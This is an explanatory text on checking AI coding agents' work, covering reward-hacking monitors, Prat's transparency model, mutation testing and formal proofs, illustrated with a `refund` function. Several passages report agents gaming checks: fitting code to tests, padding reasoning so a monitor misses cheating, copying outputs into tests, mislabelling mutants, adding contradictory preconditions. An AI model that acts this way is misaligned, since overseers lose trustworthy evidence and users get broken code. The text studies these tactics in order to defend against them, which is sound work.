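A supplier can use action logs to train the model as well as to check its work. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026), which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, proposes three criteria for a training check. It should be practical to use at scale (scalability), reflect what the user wants (faithfulness), and remain reliable as the model learns to exploit it (robustness). The team argues that common methods usually meet only two.

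| Check | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | Only in part | Fairly |
| AI judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human expert | No | Yes | Yes |

The team trained a coding model on repair tasks with a monitor that read its commands, network use, version-control activity and file edits. The monitor checked these against a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original fix online, and reduced the reward when it found a match. An AI reviewer regularly examined new attempts and added any shortcuts it found to the list.

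Training with the monitor reduced the share of attempts that passed the tests while using a listed shortcut from 28.57 to 0.56 per cent, averaged over three versions of SWE-bench. The share that passed without a listed shortcut rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent. The total pass rate fell from 68.8 to 61.1 per cent, so someone who looked only at the test scores would have preferred the model trained without the monitor.

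These figures include a shortcut only if the monitor recognised it. A shortcut missing from the list would count as honest work, and the model might have learned to use one. Updating the list reduces this risk, but the team reports no separate check, such as held-out tests, of how much gaming remained in this experiment.

The same team found a different form of gaming in web design. AI judges that scored source code and screenshots led a model to write longer and longer code. When a judge instead scored what happened as a program clicked through the page, the results were better and the code did not keep growing. This supports Guo and colleagues' emphasis on checks that run the code.

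Bowen Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that training against a monitor of a model's reasoning can teach the model to hide its intent while continuing to cheat. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, show that a good monitor score may then mean little. They trained a small model on programming problems with one visible test and several hidden ones. The easiest way to cheat was to store the visible test's answer.

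Two of their monitors cut off the model's reasoning early and prompted it for an answer. If this early answer matched the final one, the model had probably settled on it quickly, as it would if it were storing the test's answer. Training penalised this early commitment. At the end of training, the median penalty score was zero in all six runs, but the share of answers that passed the visible test and failed a hidden one ranged from 9 to 94 per cent. Runs with the same monitor differed only in their random starting conditions.

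In the runs that still cheated heavily, the model had learned to begin with generic planning and filler, so that the stored answer came after the cut-off. A third monitor, which read the model's internal activity, had worked on earlier examples, but during training it read that activity at a different point in the text. Its score was close to zero from the start, and more than 95 per cent of the answers in all three runs were cheats.

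The experiment used a small model and only three runs per monitor. The Qwen Team's monitor read actions, which are harder to disguise with filler, so it may not fail in the same way. But a score the model was trained against is not enough evidence that gaming has stopped. Zhou and Tao recommend checking behaviour separately, as they did by running the hidden tests. Hochberg's second monitor, kept out of training, serves a similar purpose.

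### When observing actions backfires

In Holmstrom's model, more information never hurts the principal. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, found an exception for experts who care about appearing competent. His model distinguishes between observing what an expert did and observing how well it turned out.

Prat's numerical example can be applied to a consultant who inspects a program and says whether it contains a certain fault. The fault is present half the time, and half of all consultants are able. An able consultant always recognises the fault when it is present, but can only guess when it is absent. A less able one always guesses. Consultants do not know whether they are able, and the client eventually learns whether the fault was present.

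If the client sees only whether the consultant was right, the consultant looks most able by being right as often as possible, and so reports honestly. The report is then correct 3/4 of the time when there is a fault and 1/2 of the time when there is not, or 5/8 of the time overall.

If the client also sees the report itself, honest reporting would lead the client to these beliefs:

| Consultant's report | Chance of being able if the fault is present | Chance of being able if it is absent |
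|---|---|---|
| "Fault" | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| "No fault" | 0 | 1/2 |

Reporting a fault never makes the consultant look worse than reporting none, and it makes the consultant look much better if the fault is there. A consultant who found no fault would therefore report one anyway, so the report is the same whatever the inspection found. It is right only half the time, and the client learns nothing about the consultant's ability.

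The result differs from Holmstrom's because the client cannot write a contract that rewards the consultant for using the evidence properly. The client can only form an opinion of the consultant and decide whether to hire them again. Prat also shows that the danger is smaller when the client can observe the consequences more reliably, because a fashionable but wrong report is then more likely to damage the consultant's reputation. However, *Costly transparency*, a later paper on such experts, finds that observing consequences can leave the principal worse off when one kind of error is much more harmful than another.

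A finished coding model need not care about its reputation, but choosing or training models by how their work looks could have a similar effect. Suppose reviewers expect a good agent to read the issue, edit `refund`, run T1 to T3 and finish. An agent that suspects T2 is wrong might have to depart from that routine, for example by stopping to question the test. If reviewers scored that session poorly, a supplier that trained on their scores could discourage the model from raising useful doubts. Prat's model is about people, so this is a possible consequence of the theory, not a finding about AI agents.

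The shop can reduce the risk by judging results before methods. It could run held-out tests first, then use the session log to investigate failures, forbidden actions and a random sample of successes. Prat describes a similar practice in Sweden, where citizens can obtain the working papers behind a public decision only after the government has implemented it.

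## Mutation testing as a check on the tests

A team with too little time to review code may also ask an AI agent to write its held-out tests, and then needs a way to check whether those tests are any good. Mutation testing does this without requiring anyone to read them. A tool introduces small faults into the program and counts how many the tests detect. This is a more direct check than the number of tests, which reveals little, or coverage, which shows only which lines ran.

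### Planting one fault at a time

The tool first runs the tests on the unaltered program, where they must all pass. It then makes a copy of the program, called a mutant, with one small change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus sign or a missing statement. The tool runs the tests on the mutant and records whether any test fails. If one does, the tests have caught, or "killed", the mutant. If every test passes, the mutant has survived. The tool then discards the copy and makes another with a different change, until it has tried every change on its list.

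The result is the mutation score:

mutation score = mutants caught / (mutants planted − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant has different code from the original but behaves the same on every input, so no test of its behaviour can detect it. *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (2025) uses this definition to grade tests written by language models.

No program can identify every equivalent mutant. For any program P, we can write a function that runs P and then returns 0. One mutant of this function returns 1 instead. If P finishes, the two give different results. If P runs forever, neither returns anything, so they are equivalent. A program that could always recognise equivalent mutants could therefore always tell whether P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. Tools can still recognise many equivalent mutants, but the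 rest stay in the count and make the score too low unless a person removes them.

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward set out the idea of mutation testing in 1978. It depends on two assumptions. The first, the competent programmer hypothesis, is that programmers write nearly correct programs, so real faults are small departures from a correct one. The second, the coupling effect, is that tests good enough to detect simple faults will also detect most complicated ones. If both are true, a few small, artificial changes can represent all the mistakes a programmer might make.

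### The refund function and its look-up version

Here is `refund` again, written with two comparisons so that a mutation testing tool has more to change. It gives the same results as the correct one-line version.

```python
def refund(total, already, request):
    amount = total - already
    if request < amount:
        amount = request
    if amount <= 0:
        return 0
    return amount
```

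The table shows five mutants and what T1, T2 and T3 make of them.

| Change | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| `total - already` becomes `total + already` | Caught | T2 gets 50 instead of 20 |
| `request < amount` becomes `request > amount` | Caught | T1 gets 100 instead of 30 |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | Caught | T3 gets 1 instead of 0 |
| `request < amount` becomes `request <= amount` | Equivalent | The two differ only when `request` equals `amount`, and then both give the same answer |
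| The guard (`if amount <= 0` and `return 0`) disappears | Survives | All three tests pass |

The score is 3 / (5 − 1), or 3/4. The surviving mutant behaves exactly like the careless version of `refund`. From it, the developer can see that the tests lack a case where the function would return a negative number without the guard. One such case is `refund(100, 0, -10)`, which should return 0 but returns −10 in the mutant. Adding this test raises the score to 4/4.

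A full score covers only the mutants on the list. If the tool also changed `amount <= 0` to `amount <= 1`, the new mutant would wrongly reject a refund of exactly 1, but all four tests would still pass. *Assessing and Improving the Mutation Testing Practice of PIT* (2016) found significant limitations in the restricted set of mutants that PIT, a popular tool, generated.

Now suppose the agent has written the look-up version, which returns 30 for a request of 30, 20 for a request of 50, and 0 for anything else. Negating its two comparisons gives two mutants, changing the two constants it compares with `request` gives two more, and changing the three constants it returns gives another three. T1 to T3 catch all seven. For example, if the first comparison checks for 31 instead of 30, T1 gets 0. The fake function scores 7/7, while the correct one scored 3/4 on the same three tests. The fake also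 passes the added test for a request of −10, because it returns 0.

The fake look-up version scores well because the agent took every constant in it from a test, so almost any change to the code makes a test fail. Its real fault is that it never does the subtraction, and a mutation tool cannot insert a fault into a missing calculation. It also violates the competent programmer hypothesis because it is far from a correct program, whereas the careless version lacks only one guard.

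Mutation testing measures whether the tests fail when the code is changed. It can show the shop that its tests are weak, which is useful when an agent has written them, but it cannot show that an agent has fitted the code to the tests. Detecting that requires held-out tests or a person who reads the function.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, tested the coupling effect on 357 faults that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs. For each fault, they compared sets of tests that differed only in the test that exposed the fault. If mutants resemble real faults, the set with that test should also catch more mutants, and it did for 73 per cent of the faults.

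The increase was often tiny. When the extra test ran no new lines of code, it caught two more mutants on average, out of roughly 640 per fault. A team watching only its overall score would hardly notice that it had gained a test for a real bug.

The 95 faults without a matching mutant are more relevant here. For 63 of them, Just and colleagues could think of no suitable small change that would have helped. In 37 of these, the program used the wrong algorithm. In seven others, the repair consisted of deleting code, in some cases only code for special handling. Repairing the look-up version of `refund` would require both changing the algorithm and deleting code.

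Just and colleagues also found that a set of tests with a higher mutation score was more likely to detect the real fault, and that mutation score predicted detection better than coverage did. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that this comparison did not account for the number of tests. A larger set catches more mutants and more real faults because it contains more tests. Papadakis and colleagues drew thousands of random sets of tests for real faults in nine C and Java programs. Most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75 when the sets varied in size, but fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20 when the sets were the same size.

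But even when the correlation across all scores is weak, the test sets with the highest scores can be better at detecting faults. Papadakis and colleagues also compared the top tenth of test sets by mutation score with random sets of the same size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the top sets detected faults more often, by an average of 11 per cent for the Java programs and 46 per cent for the C programs. There was no significant improvement for 40 per cent of the Java faults and 13 per cent of the C faults.

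Most mutants have little to do with any particular real fault, which helps explain the weak correlation. In the study by Papadakis and colleagues, fewer than 1 per cent of mutants behaved much like the real fault being studied. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* applied a looser standard to 32,002 mutants and 144 real faults, and found only 9.92 per cent of the mutants strongly coupled to a fault. A score that counts every mutant equally is therefore very noisy.

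The shop would do better to use surviving mutants as suggestions for new tests than to compare two agents by a few points of mutation score. But the score is harder to inflate than the number of tests, which an agent can raise with almost no effort by writing the same test a hundred times.

### What it costs, and what Google and Meta do

Mutation testing is slow because the tests run again for every mutant. Suppose the shop's whole product has 20,000 possible mutants and its tests take 30 seconds. A full round would take 167 hours, almost a week. The tool can save time by mutating only the lines in a new pull request, once each. A change of 61 lines, the typical size at the company that He and colleagues studied, would then take about half an hour. Running only the tests that reach the altered line might cut that by nine tenths, to three minutes. The tool can also stop testing a mutant at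 the first failure, or test several mutants at once. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, warns that simultaneous runs can interfere if they alter the same copy of the code, so each needs its own copy.

Google reduces the work in similar ways. According to *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021), the company's tool mutates only changed lines that existing tests already run. It plants one mutant per line, since mutants on the same line usually all survive or all get caught. During code review, the author and the reviewers see at most seven surviving mutants per file. Google does not compute a mutation score, because a full count would take too much computing and developers would not know how to act on the number.

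Surviving mutants also take up people's time. If 12 of the 61 mutants in each pull request survived, the shop's 200 weekly pull requests would produce 2,400 survivors. Many would not be worth a test, for instance because they alter a line that only writes to a log. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) reports that Google's developers at first judged only 15 per cent of mutants worth acting on. Leaving out unhelpful mutants by rule and choosing mutations based on past results helped raise this to 89 per cent. At those rates, the number of useful mutants among the 12 survivors in each of the shop's pull requests would rise from about two to about 11.

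Petrović and colleagues examined almost 15 million mutants from six years of mutation testing at Google. When the tool had reported mutants in a file more often, developers added more test code the next time they changed the file, and fewer of the new mutants survived. Tests did not grow in this way for files that had only coverage reports. Google did not assign projects to mutation testing at random, so teams that cared more about testing may have chosen it.

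The researchers also examined 1,502 high-priority bugs. For 70 per cent of them, the existing tests would have missed a mutant in the faulty code that the test added with the fix would have caught. A developer who had seen that mutant earlier might have written the test in time to catch the bug. The 70 per cent figure is a generous estimate of how many bugs the tool could have prevented, since the analysis tried every available mutant on each line while the real tool tries one, and the developer would still have had to act on the mutant. Of 50 bugs they inspected among the other 30 per cent, 23 had no obvious kind of mutant that would have helped. Some of these were design mistakes, which a correct implementation would have reproduced.

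*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model to write mutants that imitate past privacy faults, keeps those that no existing test catches, and then writes a test for each. From 10,795 pieces of code, it produced 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests. It judged 4,660 of these not to be equivalent to the original code and wrote 571 new tests. Engineers accepted 73 per cent of the tests they reviewed but judged only 36 per cent relevant to privacy. Of the 571 tests, 49 per cent ran no line that earlier tests had missed, so a team that judged new tests by coverage would have discarded them.

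Equivalent mutants gave Meta less trouble than the theory might suggest. When unsure answers were counted as "equivalent", 79 per cent of the mutants its language model flagged were equivalent, but it flagged only 47 per cent of all the equivalent ones. Many of those it missed differed from the original code only by a comment announcing a bug. After a simple program removed the added comments and discarded identical copies, the two figures rose to 95 and 96 per cent. The remaining mistakes waste computing time but don't reach the engineers, who review only tests that have already caught a mutant. The shop could also save reading time by reviewing new tests instead of surviving mutants.

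### How good agents' tests are

Barnes considers mutation testing especially important when one agent writes both the code and the tests. Two studies from late 2026 used it to evaluate agents' tests, with very different results.

In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust, and asked three coding agents to write new ones. They planted up to 120 mutants in each project. They also replaced every function body with code that does nothing and counted the tests that still passed, which they call vacuous.

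| Author of the tests | Line coverage | Mutation score | Vacuous tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 92.6% | 81.8% | 13.5% |
| Cursor with Grok 4.6 | 91.3% | 77.6% | 12.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.3% | 72.4% | 8.1% |
| The projects' developers | 76.2% | 62.5% | 10.7% |

All three agents did better than the developers on both coverage and mutation score. But coverage is 11 to 15 points higher than the mutation score in every row, so a team that looked only at coverage would overrate its tests, whoever wrote them.

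Part of the agents' lead came from writing more tests. Each human-written test covered 8.5 lines on average, compared with 2.2 for Claude Code and 3.7 for Cursor, but 11.6 for Codex. The lead also shrank as projects grew, and on the largest, at 5,000 to 10,000 lines, Codex did about as well as the developers. The human tests came from open-source projects, and a company with strict testing rules might have better tests.

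*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the harder task of writing tests for 165 applications from a written description, without seeing the code. The researchers built each mutant to break one requirement and leave everything else working. For instance, a mutant in the refund function might mishandle only a price correction after a refund. In 73 per cent of cases, exactly one reference test could catch the mutant. The table shows four of the six models. A test counts as valid if it passes on the real application, and the second-to-last column shows how well the same model did when it had to write the application instead.

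| Model | Mutants caught | Valid tests | Reference tests passed by its own program | Cost of writing the tests, per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

The best model missed almost half of the broken requirements even though nearly all its tests were correct. The programs it wrote itself passed most of the reference tests, so it had understood the description. Egashira and colleagues attribute the weakness to the choice of tests. In one case, a command had to accept several files, and the mutant ignored the second. Opus caught the mutant by testing with two files, while Sol tested with only one. Sol also wrote about 80 per cent fewer tests than the reference set contained. More reasoning raised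 Sol's score from 31.3 to 46.5 per cent but cost five times as much.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.4 per cent in one study and 37.7 per cent in the other. Differences between the mutants are more likely to be the main reason than the agents' inability to try out the application, because giving them a working copy to run did not change their scores. Reversing a comparison in a heavily used function makes many tests fail at once, whereas breaking one requirement may make only the test written for it fail. A mutation score therefore means little without a description of the mutants used.

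These results show a limit of having separate authors write the code and the tests. On this evidence, an agent that wrote the shop's tests from the issue alone would leave many requirements without an effective test. A person could make up for some of that by adding a few awkward cases, such as the price correction, to the agent's list.

The harness, the software that runs the agents, needs the same check because the shop relies on it to enforce rules such as the ban on editing tests. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, examined the existing tests of ten widely used agent systems, regardless of who wrote them. In the parts of the harness that handle a model's output, the tests ran 44 per cent of the lines and caught 34 per cent of the mutants on average. New tests the researchers generated for this code revealed 122 faults, and the developers have confirmed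 69 of them.

### When the mutation score becomes the target

A shop with 2,400 surviving mutants a week might tell an agent to keep writing tests until the mutation score is high enough. *Testuary* (2026) automates this. An agent edits the tests, runs them, measures the score, looks at the surviving mutants and tries again. The tool rejects a new version that fails, takes too long or lowers the score. It also checks that the tests follow common practice and allow a correct measurement. These checks are necessary because an agent working to raise a mutation score can game it, like any other proxy.

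One way to raise the score is to write tests that expect whatever the code currently returns. In the look-up version of `refund`, changing the second comparison from `request == 50` to `request >= 50` gives an eighth mutant, which T1 to T3 do not catch. A test with a request of 60 would catch it. A developer who works out the expected answer from the issue expects `refund(100, 0, 60)` to return 60. The look-up version returns 0, so the test fails and exposes the fake. An agent that runs the code and copies the result expects 0 instead. Its test passes on the look-up version and catches the mutant, which brings the score to 8/8, but a correct version of `refund` would now fail that test.

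The usual procedure favours the agent's test over the developer's. Tests must pass on the unaltered program before the tool plants any faults, so a test that reveals an existing bug fails at the start and gets no credit. Egashira and colleagues could avoid this by checking tests against a trusted version of each application, but the shop has no trusted version. Meta's system has the same limitation. It accepts only tests that pass on the current code, so tests that guard against new faults may also preserve old ones.

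Agents already write faulty tests even without a target score. Pasternak and colleagues read the records of 675 Codex runs and found that 75 (11.1 per cent) kept faulty expectations in the finished tests. Some tests required behaviour that the agent had recognised as wrong, some accepted whatever the program returned for malformed input, and others contained checks that the agent had weakened until they no longer established anything. The records do not show how much more often this would happen if the agent had a target to reach.

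An agent could also write a test that doesn't check behaviour at all. A test that compares the source code of `refund` with a stored copy fails on every mutant, because every mutant alters the text, so it gets a perfect score without running the function. Equivalent mutants, normally a nuisance, can expose such a test. No test of what the function returns can catch the mutant that changes "less than" to "at most", so a test that does catch it is either unreliable or checks the wrong thing. The shop could add a few known equivalent mutants for this purpose and leave them out of the score.

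The agent can game the score by shrinking the denominator too. If it is allowed to decide which mutants are equivalent to the original, it can label the mutant without the guard as equivalent, which raises the correct function's score from 3/4 to 3/3 without a new test. No program can check every claim of equivalence, but one counterexample refutes a claim, and a request of −10 refutes this one. The agent could also use the tool's settings to exclude files that would lower its score. The harness should prevent the agent from changing those settings, as with lint rules.

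Petrović and colleagues looked for signs that Google's developers wrote minimal tests just to get rid of mutants, and found none. Developers often objected to a mutant when the test for it would have been useless or harmful, and reviewers rejected poor tests. This is encouraging, but those developers had no score to raise, and other people reviewed their work. A team that adopts mutation testing because nobody has time to review would have neither safeguard.

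The shop can keep some of the benefit if the tool sends tests that fail on the current code to a developer instead of discarding them. Each report would show the input, the answer the test expects and the answer the code gives. For `refund(100, 0, 60)`, the developer would compare 60 with 0, which takes a few seconds for anyone who knows what the shop owes its customers. Some reports would come from mistakes in the test. In Egashira and colleagues' study, between 4 and 26 per cent of the tests were invalid, depending on the model, so the cheapest model could take up the most reviewing time.

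## Formal proof obligations

A proof can cover every possible input to `refund`, not just the ones somebody chose to test. The principal first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the function must do. The agent must then deliver a computer-checkable proof that its code meets the specification.

### From a specification to statements that need proof

Most specifications have two parts. The precondition states which inputs the function has to handle, and the postcondition states what must be true of the result. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a first specification of `refund` could be:

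```dafny
method refund(total: int, already: int, request: int)
    returns (result: int)
  requires 0 <= already <= total
  ensures 0 <= result <= total - already
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, and it limits `already` to amounts between zero and the full price. The `ensures` line is the postcondition, and it rules out a negative refund or one larger than the amount the customer can still claim.

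The verifier follows each path through the code and produces a logical statement for it, called a proof obligation. The look-up version has three paths. Whenever 0 ≤ already ≤ total, the following must hold:

- if `request` is 30, then 0 ≤ 30 ≤ total − already
- if `request` is 50, then 0 ≤ 20 ≤ total − already
- for any other request, 0 ≤ 0 ≤ total − already

The last obligation is always true. The first is false at (40, 30, 30), where the customer has 10 left to claim but the function pays 30. The second is false whenever the customer has less than 20 left. The verifier therefore rejects the look-up version, even if nobody thought to test (40, 30, 30).

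The correct function returns `max(0, min(request, total − already))`. This is never negative, and it never exceeds `total − already`, because neither 0 nor `min(request, total − already)` does. The upper bound depends on the precondition that `already` does not exceed `total`. Without it, 0 could be more than `total − already`.

Loops make proofs harder because a loop can run any number of times and the verifier cannot follow each case separately. The proof needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that reverses the digits of a number by moving them one at a time. The invariant is that moving the remaining digits would give the right answer. If that holds after every pass, it holds when no digits are left, so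 the function is correct.

Dafny and the Rust verifier Verus pass their proof obligations to an automatic solver. Lean, a language for mathematical proofs and programs, requires an explicit proof, which a small program called the kernel checks step by step. People and AI agents can use any method to find the proof, because only the kernel has to be correct. Serbanuta and colleagues point out that anyone can recheck a Lean proof from its file, whereas a Verus result is a solver's output that nobody can recheck outside Verus.

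### Making the producer supply the proof

In 1997 George Necula proposed proof-carrying code for situations where one party runs programs that another party wrote. The receiver publishes safety rules, the producer attaches a proof that the program obeys them, and the receiver checks the proof before running the program. Finding a proof can take a long search, but checking one is mechanical, so the scheme leaves the harder work to the producer, who is also best placed to know why the code works. The receiver does not have to trust the producer, because an invalid proof fails the check.

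A checked proof is strong evidence that work meets its specification, because work that breaks the specification could not have produced one. The shop's developers can read only a fifth of the changes, but a proof checker examines every one and needs none of their time. A person still has to decide whether the specification expresses the intent. *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (2026) makes the same point about mathematics, where machines can check formal proofs but people still have to judge whether the formal statement is the right one.

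Reviewers save a great deal of time by not having to read the proofs. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole code repositories, and the strongest agent wrote a median of 65 lines of code and more than 1,000 lines of proof per repository.

### How a refund specification can be too weak

The first specification of `refund` rules out overpayment but also accepts a function that always returns 0. Adding T1, T2 and T3 as further postconditions excludes that function. It does not exclude a look-up version that caps its stored answers at the remaining balance:

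```python
def refund(total, already, request):
    if request == 30:
        return min(30, total - already)
    if request == 50:
        return min(20, total - already)
    return 0
```

This function passes all three tests and never overpays, so it has a valid proof. It still returns 0 for (100, 0, 40). The full specification has to fix the answer for every permitted input:

```dafny
  requires 0 <= already <= total
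  ensures request <= 0 ==> result == 0
  ensures 0 < request <= total - already ==> result == request
  ensures request > total - already ==> result == total - already
```

The arrow means "implies". The table shows which functions each specification accepts, with an input that exposes each rejected one.

| Function | Limits only | Limits and T1 to T3 | Full specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
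| Careless (no floor at zero) | Rejected at (100, 0, −10) | Rejected | Rejected |
| Look-up | Rejected at (40, 30, 30) | Rejected | Rejected |
| Always 0 | Accepted | Rejected at T1 | Rejected |
| Capped look-up | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected at (100, 0, 40) |

Even the full specification doesn't cover inputs outside its precondition, such as the earlier price correction, (50, 60, 10). Suppose someone adds the reasonable-looking line `requires request >= 0`. The careless version's result can be negative only if the request is negative or the shop has already paid back too much, and the precondition now excludes both cases. The careless version would therefore have a valid proof that it meets the full specification, but it would still return −10 after the price correction.

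Dafny offers some protection because it must prove that the precondition holds wherever verified code calls `refund`, and it could not do so for the code that handles price corrections. But it does not check calls from an unverified web page. The shop would do better to drop the precondition and require the result to equal max(0, min(request, total − already)) for all inputs.

A contradictory precondition makes every proof succeed. If an agent adds `requires total < already` to the existing `requires 0 <= already <= total`, no input satisfies both. Every proof obligation has the form "if the precondition holds, then the postcondition holds", which is false only if some input satisfies the precondition and violates the postcondition. Since no input satisfies the precondition, there is no counterexample. A function that refunds a million to everyone would pass, and so would a postcondition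 requiring the result to be both 0 and 1. The shop can guard against this by requiring one example that meets the precondition, such as (100, 0, 40).

### What agents can prove

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave nine language models formal specifications and asked for both code and proof (*A Benchmark for Vericoding*, September 2025). For most tasks, the models had five attempts, and they saw the checker's errors after each one. Counting a task as solved if any model solved it, the success rate was 82 per cent in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. The best single model in each language solved 68, 31 and 18 per cent respectively.

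Results have improved quickly since then.

| Benchmark | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA, 189 small Lean tasks | 15% (best single model, 2025) | At least 84.7% (four agent systems, November 2026) |
| CLEVER, 161 small Lean tasks | 1 of 161 | 59 of 161 (2026) |
| VeriContest, about 1,000 competition problems in Rust | 14% (GPT-5.5, first attempt) | All of them (Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026) |

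The later VERINA figure comes from *Eureka* (2026). In the same comparison, general-purpose models given 128 attempts at each task proved only 11 to 20 per cent. The agent systems revise their work using Lean's error messages, which seems to help more than repeated guessing, although newer models may also explain part of the difference. In *P³* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 fell in between, solving 69 per cent of VERINA as a plain agent and 75 per cent when it planned the program and the proof together. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 40 per cent of 77 classical algorithms in Dafny, and a model trained for such proofs later reached 62 per cent in Lean.

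CLEVER is harder to pass because the agent must also write the specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden reference. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) found that many of the remaining failures came from faults in the benchmark. On entries with sound specifications, their best agent succeeded up to 96 per cent of the time.

The VeriContest result has the most detailed cost figures. Serbanuta and colleagues translated the Rust programs and their specifications into 1,325 Lean theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved them all in about 35 hours for $1,792, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per proof. In a second run, they gave each theorem to the cheaper GPT-6 Luna first and used Opus only for the 179 that Luna failed to prove, which reduced the recorded cost to $643.

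Serbanuta and colleagues built the verifier they tested. Their agents had up to 40 official checks per theorem, whereas the 14 per cent figure is for a single attempt. To separate the effect of the verifier, they gave Opus 5.5 the benchmark's original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest proofs, allowing ten attempts. It solved 49, at a median cost of $0.92. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from better models and repeated feedback, though Opus may have seen the published Verus proofs in training.

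### Larger systems

Competition problems need only a function or two, but software such as a shop's payment system has many parts that depend on one another. *Vero* covers 43 repositories with 743 functions and 2,705 specifications, for software such as data structures, cryptography and blockchain contracts. GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting completed 27 repositories within the 90-minute limit for each, and its total spending came to $106 per completed repository. It met 87 per cent of the specifications. Ten repositories were not completed by any of the four agent configurations, and in one of these, on the theory of real numbers, no agent proved anything. Stronger models have come out since the study.

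One repository contains a savings contract with 23 specifications. Every agent proved the same 17, which describe a single call to the contract, such as the rule that only the owner can close it. No agent proved the other six, which concern every state the contract can reach after any sequence of calls. For the shop, "no refund exceeds the remaining balance" is a property of a single call, while "no customer ever receives more in total than they paid" covers every sequence of purchases, corrections and refunds. Proving the second property could replace reading thousands of lines of payment code, but agents found this kind of property hardest to prove.

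People verified systems of realistic size long before AI agents could help, but only with great effort. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof for the operating-system kernel seL4, which had about 8,700 lines of C code. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, and the project took about 20 person-years.

### Should coding benchmarks require proofs?

*AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, a position paper by Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues listed by the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that benchmarks should include proofs as well as tests. The paper calculates that if a bug affects one input in 10,000, the chance that 1,000 random tests all miss it is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. Careful testers do better by choosing likely trouble spots, but they must anticipate them. For example, a binary search in Java's standard library failed on very large arrays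 for nearly a decade because nobody had tested one that large. The paper also warns that developers train models towards whatever benchmarks measure, so test-only benchmarks may produce models that can write code but cannot prove anything about it.

The researchers measured the gap by having Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 write programs for two Lean benchmarks, VERINA and VeriBench. If a program passed its tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and then up to 50 to prove it wrong. On VERINA, 142 of Claude's 189 programs passed the tests. Claude proved 29 of these correct and could not settle the other 113. On VeriBench, it proved one correct and could not settle 59. Neither model proved any of its passing programs wrong.

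The experiment therefore did not show that the tests let bad programs through. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the unsettled programs are probably correct, but argue that users still lack checked evidence of this. They also predicted that better provers would shrink this group. The later results on VERINA suggest they were right and that weak provers caused most of the gap they measured.

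They also present six real bugs from SWE-bench projects whose existing tests had passed the faulty code. For each bug they wrote a specification, with a median of 28 lines, that the repaired code meets and the faulty code breaks. One bug was in a function that should list the rearrangements of a sequence that leave no item in its original place. The specification requires every accepted rearrangement to have this property, but a function that rejects everything would also satisfy it. This is the same weakness as in the limits-only specification of `refund`, although here the researchers chose to target only the known fault.

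The case against requiring proofs is strongest for these examples. The researchers already knew the bugs when they wrote the specifications, and a developer with the same knowledge could have written a test, such as one using the input [1, 0], which exposes the rearrangement bug. They also selected the six examples from about twenty attempts, leaving out some that relied on assumptions about the surrounding code. Better tests might have provided much of the benefit for less work. Amrollahi and colleagues agree that better tests are worth having, but no finite set of tests covers every input.

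Another objection is that a proof moves the gaming from the tests to the specification. Proponents reply that a specification is easier to review than a test suite, since it is a single written statement of what the code should do. Reviewers can still approve a wrong statement. Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* also questions whether AI systems' skill at proofs will carry over to new domains and industrial work. Galois sells verification services and supports such benchmarks, so it is not doubting the method itself.

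### What a valid proof can miss

A proof covers only what the specification mentions. The full specification of `refund` does not require the money to go to the right customer. It also takes `already` as given. If a customer who paid 100 sends two requests for 60 at the same moment, the shop may process both with `already` at 0 and pay out 120. The function still meets its specification, because the fault is in how the rest of the program calls it.

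Specifications also often omit speed. In five of *Vero*'s runs, the agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one that gave the same results less efficiently. All 250 specifications in those runs passed. An agent under pressure to prove its code may therefore deliver a program that is correct but slow. The refund page's ease of use for customers is even harder to specify than speed.

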